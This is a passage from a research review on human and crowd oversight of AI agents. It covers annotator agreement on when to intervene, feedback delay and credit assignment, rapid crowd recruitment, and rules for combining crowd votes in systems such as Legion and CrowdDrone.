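The first and second annotators both flagged three actions and both left 45 alone, so they agreed on 48 of the 56 actions, or 85.7%. By chance they would have agreed on (8/56 × 6/56) + (48/56 × 50/56), or 78.1%. That gives a κ of about 0.35. The other two pairs did worse.

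| Annotators | Flags each made | Actions both flagged | Shared flags expected by chance | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 8 and 6 | 3 | 0.9 | 86% | 0.349 |
| First and third | 8 and 15 | 3 | 2.1 | 70% | 0.092 |
| Second and third | 6 and 15 | 0 | 1.6 | 63% | −0.181 |

Modgil measures agreement among all three together with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for more than two people, and gets 0.047. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 to draw even tentative conclusions.

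Reporting these figures to three decimals overstates their reliability. If the second and third annotators had placed their flags at random, they would have had none in common about 14% of the time, so the negative κ is weak evidence that they held opposite views. Random flags would also produce no unanimous flag about four times in five, so that result isn't surprising either. Still, people with shared instructions did strikingly little better than random. Modgil acknowledges that three people and one record cannot establish how subjective such judgements are in general.

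Haste is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the annotators were reading a record and didn't have to keep up with a live agent. Exact-match scoring may be part of the problem. The agent's worst stretch ran from roughly action 29 to action 50, so the annotators could have interrupted it at about twenty different points. If one person flags action 41 and another flags action 42 for the same reason, this counts as disagreement under κ. A live system that pooled flags over several actions would combine the two into one alarm.

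The annotators also disagreed about what the agent needed. The third annotator marked *clarify* on 13 actions and never used *pause*, while the first used all three labels. Agreement was weak on *reflect* (alpha 0.226) and below chance on *clarify*. Modgil suggests treating where to intervene and how to intervene as separate problems. A live interface could have one button for "something is wrong" and leave any question about the remedy until afterwards.

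On the first attempt, one annotator marked 53 of the 56 actions *clarify*, apparently thinking that the task was to describe each step. Modgil discarded the attempt, explained again that flags should be rare and had the annotator start over. This made the annotator's flags much rarer, but the group's agreement on *clarify* was still below chance. In a crowd, a worker who flags nearly everything adds a vote to nearly every action, so a rule that requires two flags in effect requires only one from the other workers. Weighting workers by their reliability would eventually correct this, but a short practice round with feedback would catch the problem before the worker's flags counted.

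Modgil also gave the same instructions to three language models and compared their flags with the first annotator's. The smallest, gpt-5.4-mini, never called for an intervention. The larger gpt-5.4 rarely did so when given only the agent's last three thoughts. When given the whole record up to that point, it called for *reflect* on 18 actions, one of which the annotator had marked. Claude, with the shorter context, called for *reflect* 13 times and matched two of the annotator's five. In an earlier run with the same settings, it called for *reflect* six times and matched three, so a single run is a poor measure of how well a model does this task.

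The usual score for such comparisons is F1, which combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of the annotator's flags that the judge finds. The best model score in the main runs was 0.22 out of 1. Even on an easier test, where any kind of flag counts as a match, the second annotator scores only 0.43 against the first, and the third scores 0.26. A model can hardly be expected to match one person's flags much better than another person does.

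Modgil's simplest automatic alarm tracked an estimate of the agent's frustration and went off when the estimate passed a fixed level. Across five records, alarms of this type fired on 39% to 83% of actions. A later erratum traced this to the software, which had no rule that could lower the estimate and never ran the gradual decay that should have lowered it. Once the estimate passed the threshold, the alarm kept firing. Human flag counts can be ambiguous too. If an agent is stuck for twenty actions, one worker may press once at the start and another may press twenty times, unless the instructions say which to do.

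### When the right answer is on the screen

People agreed far more often in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026). The agent receives a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. It must either act or ask a question. Asking which draft the user means is a mistake if only one is addressed to Sam, but correct if two are. A rule-based program with access to the right answer serves as the supervisor, and Zavattari and colleagues checked its verdicts against those of two people.

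An independent annotator, who did not have the right answers, judged 60 of these short episodes and agreed with the program at κ = 0.900. The other annotator, the paper's first author, agreed with the program at κ = 0.933, but a code in the episode names gave away the answers, which the author reported not noticing. The two annotators agreed with each other at κ = 0.967. Since roughly half of the episodes called for an intervention, a κ of 0.900 means about three disagreements in 60, and 0.967 means about one.

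Explicit rules may not explain the high agreement. Modgil's three annotators also had identical written rules and still disagreed about nearly everything. Neither study compared people with and without written rules on the same material, and the studies differ in other important ways, so the two results cannot isolate the effect of the rules.

One possible reason for the low κ in Modgil's study is that annotators flagged only between 11% and 27% of the actions. Annotators who agree on 95% of items get a κ of 0.90 if they each flag half of them, but only 0.72 if they each flag a tenth, because chance agreement rises from 50% to 82%. Rare flags could therefore lower κ from 0.90 to about 0.7, but that is still twice the highest κ in the study.

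The rest of the gap probably comes from what the annotators had to judge. Anyone can check on the screen whether a request fits one item or two, but whether an agent should stop at action 33 depends on what it would do if left alone. This agent eventually fixed the bug. Each short episode also needed only one verdict, so annotators didn't have to choose among twenty possible moments. Written criteria help most when they turn a judgement into something people can check, but Modgil's instructions included phrases such as "searching aimlessly", which leave the judgement to the annotator.

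One of Modgil's automatic triggers is a checkable rule that flags the agent when it has issued the same command three times in five actions and got at least two errors. People applying this rule would probably show high agreement too, but a program can apply it without them. Crowds are most useful for mistakes that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, but people are also likely to disagree about those mistakes. Pac-Man has both kinds, since nearly everybody will flag a step into a ghost, but people may disagree about whether to flag a wasteful route through the maze.

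The few remaining disagreements in the study by Zavattari and colleagues are a small example of what people can add. Each involved a clarifying question that offered the user an option that didn't belong. The program's rules had no category for this fault, and Zavattari and colleagues propose adding it first to the next version.

People could also judge whether an agent had improved. In a second test, the independent annotator saw 60 shuffled episodes from before and after a change to one of the models, without knowing which were which. The annotator found 81% fewer occasions to intervene after the change, and the program found 87% fewer. A crowd could therefore measure an agent's progress fairly well even if its members disagreed about a few individual cases.

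In this second test, the annotator's agreement with the program was initially κ = 0.791. The annotator had pressed "n" instead of "y" three times, and correcting these slips raised κ to 0.921. Over 60 episodes, that reduced the disagreements from about five to about two. The annotator could correct the slips because the episodes were recordings. In a live game, the wrong key would already have taken effect, so a real-time interface needs either a quick way to undo a press or enough workers to outvote a slip.

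People can agree that an agent made a mistake without knowing its cause. Zavattari and colleagues had first planned to study a different failure, in which agents asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again. This happened in 45% to 67% of episodes across three models, and anyone watching would have flagged it. But the surrounding software had not shown the agents their own earlier question. When the researchers showed it to two of the models, the failure disappeared. Training the agents on flags might instead have taught them never to ask twice, even when a second question was needed.

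By their measure, watching becomes most of a supervisor's workload when an agent errs less often. The measure counts one unit for each episode watched and two for each intervention. With Phi-4, which asked needless questions much less often than the other four models, a simulated supervisor watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, so watching made up 61 of the 81 units. The simulated supervisor doesn't get bored, but a person who finds something to correct in only one episode out of six may start to lose focus, as the volunteers on the surveillance feeds did. Shorter shifts would help. Designers could also mix in recorded clips with known mistakes, which would give workers something to find and show who is still paying attention.

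## How quickly a crowd can be recruited and respond

Three delays separate an agent's mistake from a usable crowd signal. People have to get to their screens, each of them has to notice the mistake and press a key, and the software has to collect enough key presses to act on. Getting people to their screens used to take the longest. In the systems that Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues reviewed in *Crowds in Two Seconds*, it took from 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

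### Getting people to the screen

Bernstein and colleagues' retainer model pays workers half a cent to one cent a minute to wait. A worker accepts the job in advance, reads the instructions and keeps the browser tab open while doing other things. When the system needs people, the page plays a chime and opens a pop-up that the worker must dismiss.

They tested this with 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers waited for a random time and then had to click on the verbs in a paragraph. When the longest possible wait was under ten minutes, 46% to 61% of workers dismissed the pop-up within two seconds and 69% to 84% within three. When it was thirty minutes, the median response took ten seconds and only half the workers finished the task. With waits of up to ten minutes, a 3-cent bonus for returning within two seconds raised the share who did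 so from 25% to 61%, and the share back within three seconds from 50% to 74%.

To have w workers within t seconds, a system needs about w/P of them on retainer, where P is the share who return in that time. For three seconds P is 0.74, so getting five workers takes 5/0.74, or about seven, on retainer. Seven is enough only on average. If workers respond independently, fewer than five would arrive in time in roughly one call out of four, while a retainer of ten would supply at least five 98% of the time. At half a cent a minute each, keeping ten people waiting costs $3 an hour. Each person earns thirty cents an hour, which is acceptable, if at all, only because they can do other paid work while they wait.

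When a crowd watches an agent continuously, this delay matters mainly at the start and whenever a worker leaves. It matters much more when an agent runs alone and calls for help occasionally, because every call includes the delay. The figures are also old, since Bernstein and colleagues ran their experiments in April 2011, usually with 8 to 15 workers waiting at once. Huang and Bigham point out in *A 10-Month-Long Deployment Study of On-Demand Recruiting for Low-Latency Crowdsourcing* that most evaluations of such systems were short, even though these marketplaces change over time.

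### Noticing and pressing

Lasecki and colleagues measured the delay of their Legion system by having workers watch a web page through Legion and type the random key it displayed. The delay, which includes the network and software as well as the person, averaged 855 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 743 milliseconds. Since a delay can't be negative, a spread that wide suggests that most presses came faster than the average and a few came seconds late.

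People are faster when they have only one key to press and no video link to wait for. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, asked 1,000 workers to press the spacebar whenever they saw polka dots of a certain colour. Their average reaction time was 378 milliseconds (standard deviation 92). Some of the gap between the two results must come from Legion's video and network, and some from having to find the right key, but we can't tell from these tests how much each contributes.

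In the retainer experiment, workers who had already dismissed the pop-up took a median of 3.35 seconds to click on their first verb. In *Bolt*, Lundgard, Yang and colleagues had workers move a game character out of the way of lightning. They chose correctly 65% of the time in half-second rounds and 81% in two-second rounds. Neither task required much judgement, so a worker who has to decide whether a turn is dangerous will probably take longer.

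### Waiting for enough votes

Legion's one-second voting windows add half a second on average, because each press has to wait for its window to close. This brings the total delay to about 1.4 seconds, enough time for a Pac-Man agent that makes fourteen decisions a second to make 19 more.

Windows also separate votes that respond to the same event. Suppose a ghost appears 0.2 seconds into a window. One worker presses "up" 0.5 seconds after it appears and another after 1.3 seconds, so the second vote falls into the next window, when Pac-Man may already be somewhere else. A shorter window reduces the wait but splits more votes. Legion could avoid the wait by passing one elected worker's keys straight to the robot, and keeping a running total of the evidence also avoids it.

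Bernstein and colleagues detected agreement before workers had answered. In their camera application, workers move a slider through a ten-second video to find the best frame for a photo. When at least a third of them stay within the same quarter of the video for two seconds, the software restricts everyone to that quarter and repeats the process. The median time from request to photo was 11.6 seconds. The first worker arrived after 2.2 seconds, so most of the time was spent looking and deciding.

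The first of several independent workers took 13.6 seconds to choose a frame, and a separate round of voting took 41.9 seconds. Voting produced the best photos, with an average rating of 6.6 out of 9 against 5.8 for photos chosen by early agreement, although ratings varied widely. Eight workers on retainer returned five opinions on a simple choice between two pictures in as little as five seconds.

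### Which action the flag refers to

By the time a worker's flag arrives, the agent is doing something else. Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man acts five times a second and wrongly turns toward a ghost, and the flag arrives 0.8 seconds later. The agent has taken three more actions since the turn and is starting a fourth. If the fourth is turning back to escape the ghost, a program that attaches the flag to it will teach the agent not to escape.

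Subtracting a fixed 0.8 seconds would work only if every press took that long. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, instead spread each piece of feedback over several recent actions. Their method, TAMER, trains a model to predict how a person would rate each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If an action lasted from tₛ to tₑ and the feedback came at time t, the action's share of the credit is

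credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t − tₑ to x = t − tₛ,

where f is an assumed probability distribution of human delays. The credit is thus the probability that the person was responding to that action. Knox and Stone gave no credit to anything less than 0.2 seconds old, since nobody reacts that fast. For Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill and the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to neural networks that learn from screen images, and widened the range to between 0.2 and 4 seconds.

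Applied to the example, the rules divide the credit for the flag as follows.

| Action | When it ran | Newest action only | Delays of 0.2 to 0.6 s | Delays of 0.2 to 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 earlier actions | −3.2 to 0 s | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| The wrong turn | 0 to 0.2 s | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Next action | 0.2 to 0.4 s | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Next action | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Next action | 0.6 to 0.8 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
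| Newest action | from 0.8 s | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The narrow range misses the wrong turn. It may suit a trainer sitting at the agent's own computer, but Legion's average delay of 855 milliseconds lies outside it. The wide range includes the wrong turn but gives it only a nineteenth of the credit, so learning depends on repeated flags. Over many flags, the wrong turn is in the range nearly every time, while the actions around it vary and also occur in stretches of play that nobody flags. However, if the agent always approaches the junction along the same corridor, the harmless moves in the corridor will receive as much disapproval as the turn.

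Ignoring the delay in human feedback can cancel its benefit. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues tested this in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), using a small maze and a program in place of the human observer. The program's feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. Adding the feedback directly to the maze's reward helped the agent when there was no delay, but with the delay it did only about as well as an agent that received no feedback.

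DQN-TAMER keeps two separate estimates for each action, one of future game reward and one of human feedback. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum, and the weight on human feedback shrinks over time. Like Deep TAMER, the algorithm attributes feedback to recent steps. It outperformed the alternatives even though it incorrectly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. That is encouraging, because nobody knows a crowd's true delays exactly, but two steps is short compared with Legion's average delay, which amounts to twelve steps at fourteen decisions a second.

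Delays in taking over control are harder to model because reaction time is only one cause. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervising a simulated car sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Treating all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, probably because many of them were fine.

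Zhu and colleagues therefore asked people afterward to rate how late they had been, on a four-level scale from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that they couldn't prevent. Their algorithm uses these ratings to learn which behaviour leads to takeovers. On a simulated highway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a policy that only imitated what people did after taking over. With much less accurate ratings, the 34% rose to 58%. A crowd could answer the same question, though this would add some time to each takeover.

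Late suggestions may do even more damage than late flags. Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021), in *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, note that people and programs work at such different speeds that it is hard to tell which of the agent's states a suggested action was meant for. "Up" may be the right move at one junction but lead into a ghost four moves later. Spreading that suggestion over nineteen states, as Deep TAMER spreads feedback, would recommend going up even where a wall blocks the way.

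### Recovering late presses by shuffling

Krishna and colleagues estimated much more precisely what each press referred to, though their workers were labelling images, not supervising an agent. The workers watched ten images a second and pressed the spacebar when they saw, for example, a dog. By the time a worker pressed, several more images had passed. The method models this delay with a normal distribution, fitted to images whose labels are already known.

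Suppose a worker presses 378 milliseconds after an image appears. Based on the reaction times from the polka-dot test, there is a 43% probability that the worker meant that image, and a 24% probability for each of the images just before and after it. One press therefore leaves considerable doubt, but each worker sees the images in a different random order. When a second worker presses for the same dog image, the images around it are different, so only the dog image gains probability from both presses.

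Five workers who each spent a tenth of a second on an image used half a second of labour in total. The usual method, with three workers taking 1.7 seconds each, used 5.1 seconds, about ten times as much. Precision, the share of selected images that showed the target, was 97% for both methods. Recall, the share of target images that workers found, was 96% with the usual method and 81% with the fast one. Ten fast workers raised recall to 96% and used about a fifth of the usual method's labour.

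Shuffling doesn't work with a live agent, because all the workers watch the same game in the same order. If five workers flag a wrong turn, all five flags also cast suspicion on the same neighboring moves. Adding workers gives a more precise estimate of when the mistake happened if their delays vary independently, but it can't correct a delay they all share, such as slow video. Designers could shuffle short recorded clips for later review, as long as people can judge a move without seeing much of what came before.

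Workers in the same study needed at least 400 milliseconds between targets to find more than 70% of them. An untrained agent that acts five times a second may make mistakes more often than that, in which case a crowd would miss many of them. Workers were also poor at noticing that something was missing. When they had to press a key for images without a dog, recall was 31%, and reaching 90% required slowing the stream to half a second per image. An agent's failure to stop is this kind of mistake, so workers may flag it later and less often than a collision.

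After each press, the interface briefly showed the last four images, which reassured workers that a late press still counted. An oversight system could easily copy this feature, for example with a page for supervising Pac-Man that shows the last few moves and lets the worker click on the bad one.

### Collecting answers in advance

Bolt, the system built by Lundgard and colleagues, removes the human delay from the moment of decision by asking people beforehand. Its test game takes place on a four-by-four grid where lightning strikes four cells. The character can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The system works in four steps:

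1. From the character's current position, it generates the situations that could come next, starting with the nearest.
2. It shows these to workers as if they were happening now, and each worker answers as many as possible.
3. It stores the answers and combines those for the same situation by plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins.
4. When the game reaches one of the situations, it looks up the stored answer and makes the move.

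In ten live trials with five workers each, the median response time was 2 milliseconds. The workers were no faster than usual, but the system had collected their responses in advance. In a separate test, having the character jump from one possible future to another made no significant difference to accuracy, although Lundgard and colleagues had expected the jumps to confuse people.

Individual answers were correct 75% of the time and the plurality vote 81%. Always using the slowest worker's answer also gave 81%, while always using the fastest gave about 61%. This is a concern for live systems, which tend to act on whichever answers arrive first. *CLAMShell* (2015), for example, speeds up data labelling up to tenfold, partly by working around slow workers. Doing the same when workers judge an agent could discard the most careful judgements.

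The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often a random move would succeed. If the four bolts strike random cells, any move is safe three times out of four, so moving at random would match the average worker's accuracy. If all four strike within the character's reach, only one of its five options is safe.

Bolt's main limitation is the number of possible futures. Lundgard and colleagues estimate that 65 workers could answer about 500 situations in four seconds, for roughly $3. That comes to $2,700 an hour for only one answer per situation, with no vote. If Pac-Man and four ghosts each reach a junction once a second and can leave it in two ways, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible futures after one second and 1,024 after two. Leaving out moves that are unlikely under the agent's own policy could reduce this number, but an agent that is still learning makes many such moves.

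The method also requires a program that can generate future situations. A game has one built in, while a robot in a kitchen would need a good simulator. The stored answers are suggestions, but a system could also use them to block the agent's intended move when it conflicts with the crowd's answer.

### Giving people more time

Designers can also change the agent's speed. Knox and Stone found that trainers could easily judge individual moves in Tetris, where the agent acted less than once a second, so TAMER needed no delay correction there. If Pac-Man moved once every two seconds, a flag 0.8 seconds late would still arrive before the next move. But at that speed, 100,000 moves would take about 56 hours instead of two.

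Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, reduced this delay by slowing the agent only when it was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain of one action and highest when it rates all actions equally. In one version, the agent took slow steps when its entropy exceeded 0.1 and fast steps otherwise. Sixty participants trained a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a chair to another room. The variable-speed agent did better than fixed-speed agents on several measures. If Pac-Man took two-second steps for 5% of its moves and ran at normal speed for the rest, 100,000 moves would take less than five hours.

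Pausing the game completely makes it clear which move people are judging and lets the system wait for slow, careful answers. If recalling workers and collecting five opinions takes six seconds, 1,000 pauses add 100 minutes. Workers who are already watching would respond faster, but would have to be paid for that time.

An agent that asks for help only at moments of high entropy needs far less attention from people, who can wait on retainer between questions. Recalling them takes two or three seconds, so the agent would have to pause or send the alert early, for instance when Pac-Man enters a corridor leading to a difficult junction. An agent that asks for help or slows down only when it is uncertain will do neither when it is 99% sure of a wrong turn.

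All three options also require pausing or slowing the environment along with the agent. A simulator can freeze the ghosts, and a robot arm can often stop safely in mid-task. Knox and Stone cite helicopter flight as a case where slowing down may be impossible. In such cases, people have to respond in advance or accept that their corrections will arrive late.

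## Experiments on live consensus over the next action

If an agent can't slow down or pause, the system has to turn several people's suggestions into one action while the task goes on. Researchers have studied crowds steering a wheeled robot, a simulated drone, two human performers and a Pokémon game. None of these learned from the steering, so the studies test only whether a crowd can agree on the next action and keep agreeing long enough to finish a task.

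### Legion's five rules

Lasecki and colleagues built Legion partly to compare ways of combining workers' inputs. A user draws a box around part of the screen, describes the task, lists the keys that workers may press and names a price. Each worker sees the live video, the instructions and a meter showing how well their input has matched the crowd's. Legion then applies one of five aggregation rules:

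- *Solo* gives one worker direct control.
- *Mob* passes on every key from every worker in the order they arrive.
- *Vote* waits for the end of a one-second window, takes each worker's latest key and sends the key with the most weighted support.
- *Active* gives control to a worker chosen at random, and picks another after five windows without input.
- *Leader* gives control in each window to the worker with the highest weight, whose keys take effect immediately.

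Under *vote*, the weights change after every window:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × (total weight of the workers who chose the same key ÷ number of voters),

where α is below 1 and sets how slowly the system forgets. Suppose α is 0.9 and four workers start with a weight of 1. Three keep pressing "up" and one keeps pressing "left". After one window, the three have a weight of 0.975 and the fourth has 0.925. After twenty windows, the fourth worker's vote counts about a third as much as each of the others'. Unlike the log-odds weights described earlier, these never become negative, so Legion gradually ignores a worker who is always wrong but never reverses that worker's votes. It also treats agreement as accuracy. If the three workers are wrong and the fourth is right, the fourth still loses influence.

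*Leader* measures agreement by comparing the mix of keys that a worker presses with the crowd's mix:

agreement = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖),

where a lists the share of the worker's presses that went to each key and c lists the same shares for the whole crowd. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no key in common. If the crowd's presses are 60% up, 30% left and 10% right, a worker who presses only "up" scores 0.88 and one who presses only "left" scores 0.44. A worker who divides their presses equally between the two scores 0.94. The new weight is α times the old weight plus (1 − α) times this score. The leader is therefore the worker whose recent input has been most typical, who may not be the best driver.

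### A robot and a spreadsheet

Workers driving the robot to the kettle had to steer around obstacles, and the robot drifted to the left when told to go straight. In the spreadsheet task, workers copied a handwritten table from a photograph of a whiteboard. Lasecki and colleagues ran ten trials of each rule they tested and stopped any trial that lasted more than ten minutes.

| Rule | Robot: runs completed | Robot: average time | Spreadsheet: runs completed | Spreadsheet: average time |
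|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 4 of 10 | 56 s | not tested | – |
| Mob | 8 of 10 | 206 s | not tested | – |
| Vote | 8 of 10 | 232 s | 0 of 10 | – |
| Active | 10 of 10 | 166 s | 9 of 10 | 100 s |
| Leader | 10 of 10 | 102 s | 9 of 10 | 78 s |

For comparison, three local students averaged 46 seconds on the robot task. The fast time for *solo* is misleading because it covers only the four runs in which the worker reached the kettle.

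The robot results are weak evidence that *vote* is less reliable than *leader*. If two failures occurred at random among twenty runs, both would be in the same group of ten 47% of the time. The spreadsheet results are much clearer, since *vote* never succeeded and *active* and *leader* each succeeded nine times. Choosing the leader by agreement instead of at random made a statistically significant difference to speed on the robot task but not on the spreadsheet. Most of the benefit on the spreadsheet therefore seems to come from having one person in control at a time, whoever that is.

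*Vote* can fail even when every worker follows a sensible plan. Suppose one worker fills in the spreadsheet row by row and another column by column. After the first number, one moves right and the other moves down. If the winning key comes sometimes from one plan and sometimes from the other, numbers end up in the wrong cells. Even if most workers agree and their plan wins 90% of the windows, independently each time, ten keys in a row will all come from that plan only 35% of the time.

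Lasecki and colleagues blame this on the crowd's difficulty in settling on a single plan. The voting rule probably made the problem worse because it counts only the last key each worker presses in a time window. A worker who types "165" within one second votes only for "5". Typing more slowly would avoid this, but workers would still have to press each key in the same second as one another.

A leader can carry out a plan without waiting for votes to be counted, but nobody checks the leader's key presses before they take effect. Removing a bad leader also takes time. Suppose α is 0.9, the leader has a weight of 0.9 and the next worker has 0.6. If the leader's agreement drops to 0 while the other worker's is 1, the other worker takes over after three one-second windows. A Pac-Man agent that makes fourteen decisions a second would make 42 in that time. Lasecki and colleagues accept that a slower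 rule may be worth the delay when mistakes have serious consequences.

They also suggest two methods that they did not test. One uses *mob* most of the time and switches to *leader* where the crowd is likely to split. The other groups workers by the plan they seem to be following, so that a departing leader's replacement continues the same plan.

### What workers are paid for and what they can see

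The bonus for Legion's workers depended on how long the task took and on their agreement with the crowd. Paying for agreement discourages random pressing, but it also rewards workers for predicting what others will press. For this reason, when an early version of the page showed the winning key, workers copied it, and the quality of their input fell.

Hiding the key removed an easy way to cheat but left honest workers confused. The page showed whether Legion had last followed them or the crowd, but this evidently wasn't enough for those who complained that the robot was ignoring them.

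Lasecki and colleagues used this copying in a "co-pilot" version, in which the user's own weight is so high that the user always leads. Workers earn the largest bonus by imitating the user, who can train them this way before handing over control. Paying workers for agreement makes sense here because the user knows what the task requires.

Lesniak and Maistro (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Controller*, showed every player's input on the screen. In a copy of Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, players jointly controlled a black dinosaur that had to jump over or duck under obstacles. Each player also had a coloured dinosaur that only they controlled. If the black dinosaur hit a cactus, players could see whether they had jumped correctly and whether the others had jumped too late. Some still felt frustrated when they lost after apparently pressing the right key, and blamed the network or the software.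 But more than half of the players said they concentrated better when playing together than alone.

### Letting workers offset one another

Workers who can see the crowd's decision may also try to correct it. Lasecki and Bigham (2012) tested this in *Self-correcting Crowds* with a game in which barriers moved down the screen and workers steered a cursor sideways through the gaps. Each worker moved their own cursor between −8 and 8, and the crowd's cursor took the average of their positions.

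Suppose there are four workers and the gap is at 3. Two workers are at 3, one is idle at 0 and the fourth is paying attention. If the fourth also goes to 3, the average is 2.25 and the crowd's cursor may hit the barrier. If the fourth goes to 6 instead, the average is 3. With N workers and a gap at T, the correcting worker should go to N × T minus the sum of the other positions. This method could improve the result without the system having to work out who is reliable.

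The correction has two limits. With five workers, two of them idle at 0 and two at 3, the fifth would have to go to 9 to bring the average to 3. That is off the scale, so Lasecki and Bigham propose extending the range. Workers can also overcorrect. If two of the four workers notice the problem and both go to 6, with the others at 3 and 0, the average becomes 3.75. A worker needs to know how much others are already compensating, but the screen showed only the crowd's overall position.

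Some workers did try to compensate, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant, because many workers connected and then did almost nothing. The pay in one version also discouraged compensating. Workers earned 1 cent when their own cursor got through a gap and 2 cents when the crowd's did. For a worker who could easily get through alone, overshooting meant giving up a guaranteed cent, which was worthwhile only if it raised the crowd's chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Workers in this version mostly focused on their own cursors.

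In the other version, workers earned money only when the crowd succeeded, and those who began by overshooting quit sooner than those who didn't. Lasecki and Bigham compare the situation to the stag hunt in game theory, where everyone gains most by cooperating but each person can secure a smaller reward alone. They planned to raise the reward for the crowd's success and to show workers how much their own position was moving the shared cursor.

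Self-correction also conflicts with how Legion measures reliability. A worker who deliberately goes to 6 to bring the crowd to 3 looks like one who has misjudged the gap, so an agreement score would reduce the influence of the person doing the most to help.

### Counting votes as they arrive

Fixed windows split some decisions between two windows. Lesniak and Maistro instead let the players' presses determine when the window closes. Each press remains valid for 300 milliseconds. Once half of the players have valid presses, the system waits 150 milliseconds and then counts the presses.

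They combined these adaptive windows with weights that rise when a player agrees with the majority and fall when they don't. They first tested the system with fourteen programs, ranging from a perfect player to a random one, and then with nine university students. The score measures how long the dinosaur survived.

| Windows and votes | Average score, 14 programs | Average score, 9 students |
|---|---|---|
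| Fixed windows, equal votes | 94 | not tested |
| Fixed windows, weighted votes | 309 | 76 |
| Adaptive windows, equal votes | 474 | 194 |
| Adaptive windows, weighted votes | 852 | 255 |

Adaptive windows helped both groups greatly. Weighting helped the programs more, probably because their skills were so unequal. By the end, the perfect program and one good one could outvote the other twelve. Even so, the programs averaged 852 together, while the perfect program averaged 1,182 alone. A crowd that contains one excellent player may do worse than that player, though the system does not require anyone to identify that player in advance.

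The students were more alike, and five of the nine agreed on the key more than 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly about when to jump. With adaptive windows and equal votes, the chosen keys already matched those the Dawid–Skene method later picked from the full record. Lesniak and Maistro suggest that the weights may still have raised the score by letting a few influential players trigger the count sooner.

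Salisbury tested two other ways of avoiding the wait in CrowdDrone, where online workers flew a simulated drone with the four arrow keys. *Real-Time Majority* recounts the votes every time someone presses a key, so a single press can change the drone's direction immediately. It counts each worker's latest press from the past two seconds, weighted by how often that worker has agreed with the crowd.

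*Real-Time Borda*, Salisbury's live version of the Borda count, turns each press into a ranking. It holds separate elections for moving (forward, stay or back) and turning (left, straight or right). A press of "up" gives 3 points to forward, 2 to stay and 1 to back in the moving election, and 2 points to straight and 1 each to left and right in the turning election. A press of "left" is scored the same way, with the two elections swapped.

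If two workers press "up" and two press "left", forward ties with staying in place, and left ties with straight, at 8 points each. A program that breaks ties in favour of movement would fly the drone forward while turning it left. This would satisfy both pairs of workers, whereas an ordinary vote would satisfy only one.

However, with these scores, forward beats staying in place only if more than half of all presses are for "up", and left beats straight only if more than half are for "left". The drone could therefore move and turn at the same time only when the votes were tied. Salisbury attributes the method's speed to needing fewer votes before the drone reacts, which is hard to reconcile with the published scores. The software may have worked somewhat differently, so the results below are better evidence about the system as built than about the formula.

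Salisbury compared both methods with *mob* and *leader*, using ten runs per method on each of two courses. Between 4 and 13 workers voted in each run. They received pay as long as they voted, regardless of how good their votes were.

On a figure-of-eight course marked by thirteen rings, Real-Time Borda was the fastest method, taking 1.8 seconds less per ring than *leader*. It strayed 39 centimetres from the ideal path on average, about as far as *leader*. Real-Time Majority stayed about 10 centimetres closer to the path than *leader*, and *mob* about 15 centimetres closer. *Mob* did well because workers could correct each other's mistakes at once, but Salisbury warns that one malicious worker pressing keys quickly could take over. The experiment didn't test this, since no worker seemed to be malicious.

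The other course was a corridor in which walls suddenly appeared in front of the drone. With Real-Time Borda, the drone turned by at least 20 degrees after an average of 1.2 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for *mob*. *Leader* was slower because the drone's reaction depended on whether the leader had noticed the wall. In one run, the leader didn't react, and the drone turned only after the crowd's disagreement put someone else in control. Under *leader*, the drone also received no commands for 12.5 seconds of every minute on the figure-of-eight course, and workers pressed fewer keys. Salisbury suggests that they lost interest because their presses seemed to have no effect.

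Salisbury concludes that *leader* is often unsuitable for flying a drone, although it was the best rule in Legion. The two results are compatible because the voting methods and the tasks differed. Legion's *vote* sent at most one key a second, while CrowdDrone's methods responded to every press, and Salisbury did not include the slower version of *vote* in the comparison. Flying a drone through the next ring requires little planning, and workers can correct a small error immediately, while a spreadsheet requires long sequences of exact keys. A leader is most useful when the steps depend on one another, but a continuous vote works better when reacting quickly matters more.

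### Audiences of hundreds and thousands

Paid crowds in these experiments rarely had more than a dozen active members. *BeeMe* (Pescetelli, Cebrian and Rahwan, 2020) had a much larger crowd, an internet audience that directed two human performers through a science-fiction story on the MIT campus on Halloween night 2018. There were 1,935 logins in the hours around the event, but only 683 people wrote in the chat. The software divided the audience into two crowds, one for each performer.

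Viewers could suggest any action in words, and other viewers could vote the suggestion up or down. Most viewers ignored the voting tool and typed in the chat, which was faster. A human operator read the chat and passed commands to the performer through an earpiece, about one every 40 seconds. The operators had instructions to pass on only what the crowd agreed on, but their commands were among the crowd's most frequent suggestions only 36% of the time for one performer and 22% for the other.

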